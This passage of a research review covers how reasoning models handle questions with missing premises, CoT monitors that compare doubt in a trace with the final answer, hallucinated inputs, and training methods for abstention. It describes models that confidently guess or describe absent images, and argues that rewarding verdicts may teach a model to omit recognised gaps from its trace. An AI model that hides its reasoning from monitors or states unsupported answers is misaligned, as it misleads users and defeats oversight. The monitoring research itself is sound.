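| Sprint length missing | Insert the remark into a trace that lacks it | A rise means that writing the gap down helps the model act on it |
| Sprint length given | Insert the same remark, which is now false | A rise means that the model accepts the remark without checking the question |

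Each edit to a trace needs a comparison with neutral text of the same length. When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen's trace short, many of its decisions about whether to speak changed, but replacing the removed part with meaningless filler changed even more. The changes alone therefore don't show that Qwen relied on the removed content. Disrupting the trace pushed the model towards its behaviour without reasoning, which was to speak almost every time. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest effect.

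For the insertion test, the effect of the remark would be

abstention rate with the remark − abstention rate with neutral text.

If a model abstained on 20% of continuations from the unedited trace, 30% with neutral text added and 45% with the remark added, the remark's content would account for 15 of the 25 percentage points of increase. A third version could add doubt about the working, such as "I may have made a mistake". If that raised abstention just as much as the remark, the model would be responding to doubt in general rather than to the missing fact.

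Deleting the remark is harder, because the question still lacks the sprint length and the model can write the remark again. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that the content of a deleted sentence often reappears later in the trace. It therefore measures a sentence's importance by comparing the original trace with ones in which that content never appears. For missing premises, this method could exaggerate the remark's effect, because the traces that never mention the gap may be ones that would have ended in a guess anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by removing the remark each time it reappears instead of discarding traces that repeat it.

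Liu and colleagues came closest to the insertion test when they added an instruction to traces. But the instruction also told the model when to reply "I don't know", so the rise in abstention doesn't show whether the model's own remark would be enough to make it abstain.

If deleting the remark made no difference to abstention, the model might not use the remark, or its activations might carry the same information without it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by also erasing the answerability direction from the activations. If abstention fell only when they removed both, either the remark or the internal signal alone would be enough to make the model abstain.

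## Using doubt in the trace to flag unsupported answers

A monitor can compare what a model wrote in its trace with what it told the user. Developers have a reason to want one: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. For questions that lack information, the monitor would work as follows:

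1. Read the trace for a statement that a fact needed for the answer is missing, and record the fact, such as "the length of each sprint".
2. Drop the statement if the trace later settles the matter, for example because the model rereads the question and finds "60 metres".
3. Read the final answer for a caveat about the same fact. "How long is each sprint?", "9d metres" and "assuming 100-metre sprints, 900 metres" would all count.
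4. Flag the answer if it has no such caveat.

The caveat has to be about the missing fact. The answer "900 metres, as long as he never skips a session" has a caveat, but it doesn't address the missing sprint length. A developer could also make the third step stricter where mistakes are dangerous, so that a prednisone dose based on an assumed body weight still raises a flag. Each flag can quote the sentence from the trace so that a person can quickly check it against the question.

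The monitor can catch an unsupported answer only if the trace expresses doubt. For the two models that Gu and colleagues tested before training, even a perfect monitor would have caught only 33% and 40% of the unsupported answers. Liu and colleagues used a probe to trigger an instruction, and in principle it doesn't have this limit because it reads activations instead of the trace.

### Letting a judge read the trace

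The closest published test is an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. They normally give their judge only the final answer. For s1.1 and the Llama model trained on R1's outputs, they also gave it the trace and the answer together. The judge detected more expressions of uncertainty, so recall rose, but precision fell, especially for s1.1.

The monitor would flag roughly those cases in this experiment where the judge finds no abstention in the answer alone but finds one when it also reads the trace. In these cases, the doubt is probably in the trace and missing from the answer. The flag would be correct if the question is underdetermined and a false alarm if the question is complete.

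The judge's precision is higher than the monitor's would be, however, because the judge also counts answers that abstain openly. In an invented example, a test has 100 underdetermined and 100 complete questions. From the answers alone, the judge finds abstentions on 45 underdetermined questions and 2 complete ones. With the traces, it finds 85 and 22, so its precision falls from 96% (45 of 47) to 79% (85 of 107). The monitor would flag only the additional cases, 40 correctly and 20 incorrectly, so its precision would be 67%.

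One reason for the lost precision is that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions for answers rather than traces. The instructions describe an abstention as containing an explicit expression of uncertainty. That works well for answers, since most models rarely abstain on complete questions. In a trace, the judge can mistake a model's doubts about its own multiplication for an abstention. The s1.1 model is designed to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length, so its traces give the judge many chances to make this mistake.

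Models express doubt so often that a monitor that flagged all of it would raise too many false alarms. On problems that all the models could solve, von Recum and colleagues found doubt about the preceding reasoning in 15.3% of sentences. If such sentences occurred independently, about 96% of 20-sentence traces would contain at least one. A monitor therefore has to look for statements that a fact is missing and ignore general hesitation.

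Some traces would be easy to flag correctly. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The script that made the question had removed everything before that sentence. In its trace, s1.1 wrote several times that the problem doesn't give the ladder's length. It also wrote that the user might have forgotten to include it, and that the speed of the base isn't given either. It then tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres to find one that would produce one of the four answer options. Its final answer was just "6*sqrt(2) B".

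Another example shows that the monitor needs a rule for broken answers. The shortened question is "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" The trace includes a remark that the question isn't entirely clear, and the final answer is a single asterisk, which is neither an unsupported answer nor an abstention.

### How many flags would be right

Most questions in ordinary use probably contain enough information to be answered, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are underdetermined, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It raises 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

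In general, if a share s of questions is underdetermined, and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, then

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f).

The table keeps r at 80% and varies the other two numbers.

| Complete questions flagged | Precision if 10% of questions are underdetermined | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 14% |
| 1% | 90% | 45% |

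An 80% catch rate is also optimistic. The monitor should flag an underdetermined question only if the model answered it, and can do so only if the trace contains doubt. The DeepSeek model in Gu and colleagues' study answered about 27% of underdetermined questions despite a detection. If the monitor flagged exactly those, and still flagged 20% of complete questions, about 27 of its 207 flags would be correct, or 13%.

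A monitor would probably have a higher rate of false flags on hard questions. Peng and colleagues found far more needless rechecking on competition problems than on GSM8K, and a poorly designed monitor could mistake this rechecking for doubt about the question. Precision measured on grade-school maths would then overestimate the monitor's precision in a system that people use for research.

A monitor needs more precision if it withholds every flagged answer than if it only makes the model try again with an instruction to check for missing information. Withholding would deprive 180 people in the illustration of an answer they should have had. Trying again would deprive far fewer. With such a prompt, Gu and colleagues' models still answered at least 98.8% of complete questions, so the model might wrongly abstain on about two of the 180. The number could be higher, because complete questions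 that raise false flags are probably harder than average. The prompt also lowered accuracy by about three points.

A developer could skip the monitor and add the prompt to every question. The monitor would be worth having if it avoided most of that loss of accuracy or caught unsupported answers that the prompt didn't prevent.

### Asking about an image that isn't there

Many damaged maths problems have disputed labels. There is little room for dispute when a user asks what an X-ray shows but attaches no X-ray, so several groups have tested whether models report missing images or files.

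OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) includes a test that removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counts how often a model still answers confidently. OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so about 87% of the time and GPT-5 about 9%.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to street scenes, and sent them to models without the images. One asks, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted a response as a "mirage" if it described the absent image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning an assumption. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions researchers often add in evaluations, most models did it 90 to 100% of the time.

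A project at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) found a much lower rate. According to CMU, a researcher named Vohra analysed about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Those in the second request tasks, such as running code or reading a file, that need a tool the model doesn't have.

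| Test | What is missing | Model | Invented it or answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chart | o3 | 87% |
| OpenAI | Chart | GPT-5 | 9% |
| Asadi and colleagues | Image | Several, on average | Over 60% |
| CMU | Medical image | Several, on average | 18% |
| Anthropic | Attachment or text | Claude Mythos Preview | 6.2% |
| Anthropic | Attachment or text | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | Tool | Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% |
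| Anthropic | Tool | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, since the tests use different prompts and count different things as failures. The effect of the extra instructions in Asadi and colleagues' test suggests that prompt wording alone could explain much of the variation. The 2-point difference between the two Claude models on missing text is about 10 prompts out of 500, which could be due to chance.

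Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous models. But it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and gives more right and more wrong answers. Evidently, a model can get better at handling missing inputs without becoming more cautious in general.

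A monitor that looks for written doubt would have difficulty with the cases Asadi and colleagues describe. In the reasoning traces they compared, descriptions of absent images looked no different from descriptions of real ones. They conclude that neither accuracy nor the trace can establish that a model used an image. Their comparison relies on examples, and they don't report how often the missing image was acknowledged in a trace, so some of these traces may still contain a sign that a monitor could catch. But if a trace goes straight to the location of the fracture, the monitor would find nothing to flag.

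Two other checks could catch such cases. The simpler one is for the software around the model to confirm that a message has an attachment before passing on a question about it. The other is to run the question with and without the image and flag the answer if it hardly changes. Asadi and colleagues report that a system with this kind of comparison cut the rate of mirages to zero in a set of models that interpret heart scans, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

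Neither check is easy to apply to a question with a missing premise. A program can't tell from a message's format that James's sprint length is missing, and a user who leaves it out hasn't supplied a complete version for comparison. Detecting the gap requires working out what the answer depends on, and the trace is one of the few places where that work may already be written down.

### Signals that don't depend on the wording

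A monitor could also use features of the trace that can be measured without interpreting the text. The easiest to measure is length. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on ten datasets. Models wrote longer traces when they were more likely to be wrong. Trace length predicted correctness with an AUROC within 2 to 3 points of that for the confidence the models stated when asked (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

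Stated confidence and trace length were only loosely related, so Devic and colleagues combined them. They rescaled each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracted trace length from confidence. For example, an answer with confidence one standard deviation below average and a trace one standard deviation longer than average would score −2. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the combined score did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

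Trace length became useful for predicting errors only after reasoning training. Devic and colleagues think this is largely because long traces contain more points where the model could have continued in very different ways. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" often mark these points. Counting how often the most uncertain of these words appears also predicted errors well.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured how uncertainty changes over the course of a trace. They used three measures at every token:

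- The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17.
- The product p(1 − p) for a chosen token with probability p, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9.
- An estimate of how much that probability would vary between slightly different versions of the model, which they calculate from its gradient.

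They computed each measure for the next token in the trace and for the model's final answer, giving six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

On GSM8K, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with at most 8 billion parameters. With only the first 300 tokens, it reached 0.801 in the best case. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to correct answers. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, so the prediction was barely better than chance for some models.

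A second model can also review the trace. In Podolak and Verma's study, this review predicted errors almost as well as the first model's own stated confidence.

| Signal | What the monitor needs | What the published tests predict |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | A token count | Wrong answers |
| Shape of token uncertainty | Token probabilities, and the model's weights for one measure | Wrong answers |
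| Second model's uncertainty | The text of the trace | Wrong answers |
| Statement that a fact is missing | The text of the trace and the answer | Missing information |

Most of these signals are meant to detect errors rather than missing premises. R1 wrote more than twice as many tokens on GSM8K problems with a number removed as on the originals, so trace length would probably separate those two groups. But olympiad problems also produce long traces, so length alone can't distinguish a hard question from an incomplete one.

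These signals can also miss a model that always supplies 100 metres for James's sprints, since its trace may be short and its uncertainty low throughout. Other traces never reach an answer, which Liu and colleagues often saw on damaged competition problems. Grünefeld and colleagues excluded about 10% of samples from two of their models because those samples had no final answer, so their results don't cover this failure.

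A second model could do more than predict errors if it had a narrower task, such as naming a missing fact that the answer depends on. It might be able to do this by reading only the question. To measure what the trace contributes, researchers would have to test the second model on the same questions with and without the trace. If it did equally well both ways, developers could skip the trace and check questions before the first model starts work.

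### Who can read the trace

A monitor that looks for sentences expressing doubt needs the full trace. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone can get it from a model that runs on their own computer, but several commercial services show only a summary. A summary of s1.1's work on the ladder might describe the equations it tried and leave out the remark that the length was missing. An outside company building on such a service could still use trace length if the service reports token counts, but it couldn't reliably compare written doubt with the answer.

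Even full access helps only if models keep writing reasoning that people can follow. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that readable traces give developers an unusual opportunity to oversee models, but one that could disappear. Training might change how models use their traces, and future models might do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text. They recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's traces and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

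Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later built such measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), testing whether a monitor could infer facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. In one type of test, they changed something in the prompt that affected what the model did, then checked whether the monitor could detect the effect. They found that longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and that monitors did better with the traces than with only the models' actions and answers.

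The same design would work for questions with missing premises. Researchers could give a model either the original James problem or the shortened one, then show a monitor only the trace, with the question and any quotations from it removed. If the monitor could tell which version the model had received, the trace would contain usable evidence of the missing premise. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether that evidence was becoming harder to find.

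Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of their written thinking, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with this control doesn't necessarily leave out its doubts about a question, but a trace that expresses no doubt is less reassuring, which gives some reason to keep checking.

### Turning activations into text

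Researchers can look in a model's activations for doubt that it never writes down. A probe scores one property, such as answerability, which researchers have to choose in advance. Some newer tools instead translate activations into ordinary language. For the shortened James problem, a useful description might be "the sprint length is missing", which a monitor could compare with the final answer as it would a sentence from the trace.

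A monitor built on such descriptions would have a problem similar to the one with probes. If the activations contain the text of the question, the system that translates them might infer from that text that the sprint length is missing, so its description wouldn't show whether the original model had noticed. Researchers could check for this by giving the translator activations from an early layer, where the words are present but the model has done little processing. If the translator reported the missing length just as often from those activations, it would probably be inferring the gap from the question's text.

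## Training models to act on the missing information they notice

A monitor can catch an unsupported answer only after the model has written it. Developers would rather have the model abstain, and the easiest way to get that is to ask for it in the prompt.

Gu and colleagues compared the prompt that tells a model to first check for missing information with training they call plain reinforcement learning. The training gave 1 point for abstaining on an underdetermined question or solving a complete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 for anything else. The prompt, which was a few lines long, did about as well as the training, which took eight hours on eight GPUs. The DeepSeek model abstained on 18.6% of underdetermined questions by default and on 52.7% with either the prompt or the training. Qwen abstained on 65.8% with the prompt and 63.6% after the training.

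Such a short instruction is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, so both models could probably already find many of the gaps and point them out. The prompt mostly changed their default behavior, since it made both models act on at least 90% of the gaps they detected.

Tong and colleagues report an even larger effect in Qwen3-8B after training that rewarded only correct answers. On UMWP, the set of simple word problems, the model averaged 8.84 on a scale where a plain abstention earns 50, so it responded acceptably to at most 18% of the questions. When they instructed it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it abstained on 74%. The training had changed the model's default behavior without removing its ability to abstain. This isn't true of every model. Song and colleagues used a similar instruction, and their models still abstained on at most 8% of UMWP after this kind of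 training.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Tong and colleagues tested another prompt that asks the model to express its uncertainty, and it scored only 9.58 on their own benchmark of missing-premise problems. A model can be quite sure the answer is 900 metres, so asking how confident it is may not lead it to check for missing information.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, an instruction applied to every question, that describes when a model should abstain. It raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. They doubt that it addresses the underlying problem, which they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Results from Gu and colleagues suggest they are partly right, because the prompt fixed most failures to act on missing information, but models still often failed to notice that information was missing.

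### A verdict before the solution

Gu and colleagues' main proposal, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. The trace opens with a short review of what the question provides, a check for anything missing, and a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must end the trace immediately and explain in its final answer what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

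They first trained the models to imitate 1,091 responses in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote these responses, and its instructions included the correct verdict. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight responses to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score has four terms:

R = R(format) + R(consistency) + R(task) + R(length)

- **Format** is 1 if the response has a proper verdict and stops or continues as the verdict requires, and 0 otherwise.
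- **Consistency** is 1 if the final answer matches the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.
- **Task** uses the same points as plain reinforcement learning, but only for responses that earned both points above.
- **Length** applies only to failures and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If a model fails to abstain on an underdetermined question, a shorter response scores higher. If it fails to solve a complete question, a longer one does.

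Suppose a model gets the problem about James without the sprint length, calls it answerable, assumes 100 metres and answers 900. The response is 500 tokens long, and the batch's other failures to abstain range from 300 to 1,100 tokens. Its relative length is (500 − 300)/(1,100 − 300) = 0.25, so its length term is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.05. The table compares this response with two others.

| Verdict and final answer | Format | Consistency | Task | Length | Total |
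|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unanswerable", then says the length is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "Answerable", then 900 metres | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| "Unanswerable", then 900 metres (also 500 tokens) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Abstaining scores highest, but a model that guesses scores one point higher if it doesn't mention the missing information in its trace than if it does.

The next table gives the results. "Answered" is the share of complete questions on which the model didn't abstain.

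| Model and method | Detection | Abstention | Abstention given detection | Answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
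| Qwen, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

(For Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8% and its tables give 69.4%. The table here uses 69.4%, which fits the published rate of abstention given detection.)

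The DeepSeek model improved greatly, but Qwen did only 6.6 points better than with the prompt, and its detection rate was almost the same. Gu and colleagues also trained versions with the warm-up and the length term but no verdict, which abstained on 61.1% and 69.2% of underdetermined questions, so the verdict format added 27 points for DeepSeek and 3 for Qwen. They trained each version only once, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. They also put the rules for the verdict in the system prompt during training but don't report how the untrained models do with those rules, so some of the gain might not require training.

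Training probably reduces performance on complete questions more than the accuracy column suggests. An intermediate version of Qwen answered only 76.8% of complete questions, so its listed accuracy of 89.0% can't be a share of all of them. Accuracy therefore seems to count only the questions a model answered. If so, the final DeepSeek model solved about 80% of all complete questions (0.924 × 0.868) and the final Qwen model about 88% (0.947 × 0.934). The losses would then be about 12 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen, rather than 5 and 4.

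### A penalty for reasoning past the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues don't ask for a verdict. They let the model reason freely and penalise whatever it writes after it has noted that information is missing. Their sufficiency-aware reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A judge finds that sentence. If it finds none in the first 1,000 tokens, there is no penalty.

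Suppose the model notes the missing sprint length in the fifth sentence of its trace about James. If it writes 20 sentences before abstaining, the penalty is 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.375 and the reward is 0.625. If it stops after six sentences, the reward is about 0.92.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention rose by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. The results section also gives a gain of 17.5 points, which may be an average over all the rewards they tested. All the models, including the untrained ones, had a prompt warning that information might be missing, so these gains are beyond what that prompt achieves alone.

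For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for accuracy alone, and with that reward minus a penalty for every token over a limit. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter models did on AbstentionBench. The last column is the average trace length on unanswerable questions for all four models.

| Reward | Abstention, subjective questions and false premises | Abstention, other questions | Accuracy, other questions | Tokens |
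|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46% | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Sufficiency-aware | 61% | 77% | 72% | 591 |
| Accuracy alone | 73% | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length | 73% | 84% | 64% | 243 |

Rewarding accuracy alone raised abstention more than the sufficiency-aware reward did, so the penalty for extra reasoning isn't what makes models abstain. The penalty does make traces much shorter, without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes. One reason may be that it also applies to complete questions, where it discourages the model from saying that something is missing.

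Some of the grade-school maths results are hard to reconcile with the small loss of accuracy. Three of the four final models solved 72 to 76% of complete problems, but earlier checkpoints from the same training runs solved 92 to 95%. Either further training lowered accuracy by about 20 points, or the published table mixes results from different test sets.

### Rewarding the more useful response

A user who forgot to give the sprint length would probably prefer "How long is each sprint?" to "I can't answer this." The sufficiency-aware reward is the same for both responses. Judge-Then-Solve is worse for users who would like a formula, because its judge counts "9d metres" as a failure to abstain.

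Tong and colleagues' method, Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning, instead uses their scores for the five kinds of response as the reward, from 1.0 for asking to −1.0 for a silent guess. A language model makes the training questions by splitting a complete problem into its conditions, graphing which steps depend on which conditions, and then removing or altering a condition on the path to the answer. One example changes "between" to "with" in a problem where Rekha sits between Shalini and Neetu, so nobody can work out who is in the middle. Tong and colleagues made 120,000 such problems, and about 30% of the training questions had a missing premise.

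The table compares this with training that rewards only correct answers and with Song and colleagues' method, which also rewards "I don't know" on damaged problems. The first two result columns show scores out of 100 on underdetermined questions, and the last shows accuracy on complete ones.

| Model | Rewarded responses | Tong and colleagues' benchmark | SUM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answers only | 8.7 | 9.4 | 93.9% |
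| Qwen3-8B | Also "I don't know" | 48.7 | 43.0 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ask, condition or abstain | 51.7 | 46.9 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answers only | 5.3 | 6.2 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Also "I don't know" | 49.4 | 42.0 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ask, condition or abstain | 57.2 | 46.6 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers only | 6.2 | 7.1 | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also "I don't know" | 51.3 | 45.0 | 83.3% |
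| Llama-3.1-8B | Ask, condition or abstain | 53.6 | 51.6 | 81.4% |

The new method scores highest on underdetermined questions for every model, but an average of 51.7 isn't strong evidence that the model has learned to ask useful questions. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 50, and so would a model that asked half the time and guessed silently the other half. During training, plain abstention appeared first, and formulas and requests gradually replaced some of it, which suggests that the models were learning the more useful responses, but slowly. The scores also use the same categories as the reward, which favours the new method over Song and colleagues' method.

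Tong and colleagues' formula depends on the type of response, so a request for an irrelevant fact could earn as much as the right question. *Abstain-R1* instead compares what the model says is missing with a reference explanation. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 0.3, or 1.0 if the model also names the right gap, and abstaining on a complete question loses a point. On the James problem, "I need to know how many sprints he runs" would earn 0.3, while "I need the length of a sprint" would earn 1.0. The trained model has only 3 billion parameters but is competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions.

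### Over-abstention, transfer and use to the user

| | Judge-Then-Solve | Sufficiency-aware reward | Ask, condition or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on complete questions | 7.6% and 5.3% | 18.4% (one model) | Not reported |
| Training questions | Mostly maths | Maths and AbstentionBench | Maths |
| Underdetermined test questions beyond maths | History, science and medicine, pooled with maths | AbstentionBench | Logic and everyday problems, pooled with maths |
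| Response with the highest reward | A statement that information is missing | Any abstention | A request for the missing fact |

The over-abstention rates come from different questions and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 18.4% rate is for a Qwen model that correctly abstained on 83.4% of unanswerable questions. On the same test, Liu and colleagues' probe method correctly abstained on 79.2% of unanswerable questions and had an over-abstention rate of 33.3%. Tong and colleagues report only accuracy, but they show how easily this kind of training can go too far. In a small experiment, increasing the share of missing-premise problems in training from 10% to 50% raised the score on their benchmark from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 82.1%.

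Whether training beats a prompt depends on how common underdetermined questions are. If they make up 100 of every 1,000 questions, Judge-Then-Solve would make the DeepSeek model abstain correctly on about 36 more questions than the prompt would, and wrongly on about 65 more. For Qwen, it would add about 7 correct abstentions and 37 wrong ones. Training Qwen would then be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer did more than five times as much harm as a needless abstention, which may well be true for questions about drug doses but probably isn't for homework questions.

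There is little evidence on whether this training transfers to new subjects or new kinds of problem. Gu and colleagues trained mostly on maths and tested on other subjects too, but they published only the combined results, so the improvement on medical questions could be much smaller than the average. Tsvilodub and colleagues' models had seen other questions from AbstentionBench in training. Even within maths, training on one kind of damaged problem may not help much with another. When Tong and colleagues trained a model on TreeCut, a set of computer-generated word problems with a necessary condition removed, it scored only 15.4 on their benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training on SUM.

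None of these tests measures whether the user ends up better off. Nobody replies after a model asks for the sprint length, so the tests don't show whether a model that asks a good question would also use the answer.

### Whether a rewarded verdict is still evidence

Before such training, a model got no direct reward for writing "no sprint length is given" in its trace, which is part of why the remark is useful to a monitor. Judge-Then-Solve rewards the model for its verdict as well as its final answer.

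After this training, users would see far fewer unsupported answers, but a monitor that compares the trace with the answer would miss nearly all of those that remained. Per 100 underdetermined questions, the untrained Qwen gave 79 unsupported answers, and its responses showed that it had detected a gap in 32 of those cases. The trained model gave 28 unsupported answers, and its responses showed that it had detected a gap in an average of only 0.5 of them.

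A model that notes a gap but guesses anyway can remove the mismatch by abstaining or by no longer noting the gap. Judge-Then-Solve gives 3 points for an honest abstention, 2.05 for a guess labelled "answerable" and 1.05 for a guess labelled "unanswerable", so either change raises the reward. The sufficiency-aware reward similarly gives a guess 0.5 if the trace never mentions the gap, but 0.125 if the fifth of 20 sentences mentions it.

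Qwen's results weakly suggest that some of this happened. The version trained without a verdict detected missing information in 78.0% of cases and abstained in 69.2%, so in 8.8% it detected missing information but answered anyway. With the verdict, that 8.8% fell to 0.5%, as detection fell by 5.1 points and abstention rose by 3.2. More of the drop therefore came from responses no longer mentioning missing information than from extra abstentions. Each version was trained only once, so this could be chance, and the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose by 21 points in the same comparison.

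Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to delay mentioning missing information, since that also reduces the penalty. They found no sign of it. The first mention stayed in roughly the same place in the smaller models and came earlier in the larger one. But they don't report how many traces stopped mentioning missing information, which would avoid the penalty completely.

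Gu and colleagues argue that Judge-Then-Solve preserves the model's uncertainty, citing a rise from 0.36 to 0.63 in the average entropy of its next-token probabilities on underdetermined questions. This is weak evidence because the two averages come from very different text. A long calculation contains many predictable tokens, while a short explanation of what is missing can be worded in many ways.

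Training can also make traces more informative. After plain reinforcement learning, a judge found 40% less unproductive hesitation in Qwen's traces on hard, complete maths problems and 28% less in the DeepSeek model's. Both models solved about as many problems as before. A monitor would raise fewer false alarms on traces with less habitual doubt. Plain reinforcement learning also raised detection in both models, even though its reward for abstaining depended only on the final answer. A remark about a missing fact is probably better evidence from a model trained this way than from one rewarded for its verdict.

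Gu and colleagues didn't test whether the verdict reflects what the model recognised. The model might have learned to spot signs of a damaged problem and then write a plausible review for its verdict, especially since GPT-5.2 was given the correct verdict when it wrote the training examples. One could check this with the paired questions suggested for probes, which ask how many sprints James runs and how many metres he runs. The model should judge only the second "unanswerable" and name the sprint length as the missing fact.

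A second check is to insert a false "unanswerable" verdict after the complete problem, as in the proposed test of inserted remarks. If the model doesn't abstain but objects that the problem gives 60 metres, the rest of the response still provides some independent evidence.

Neither check would reveal a gap that the model had recognised but left out of its trace. To detect one, researchers would need a probe that reads the activations at the end of the question, before the verdict, and that passes the controls for superficial cues. They could train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for the final answer only and the other for the verdict as well, and fit a probe to each. They would then compare the traces in which the model guesses even though the probe detects a gap. If the copy rewarded for its verdict mentioned the gap less often in those traces than the other copy,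 the reward would have taught it to leave out what it had recognised.
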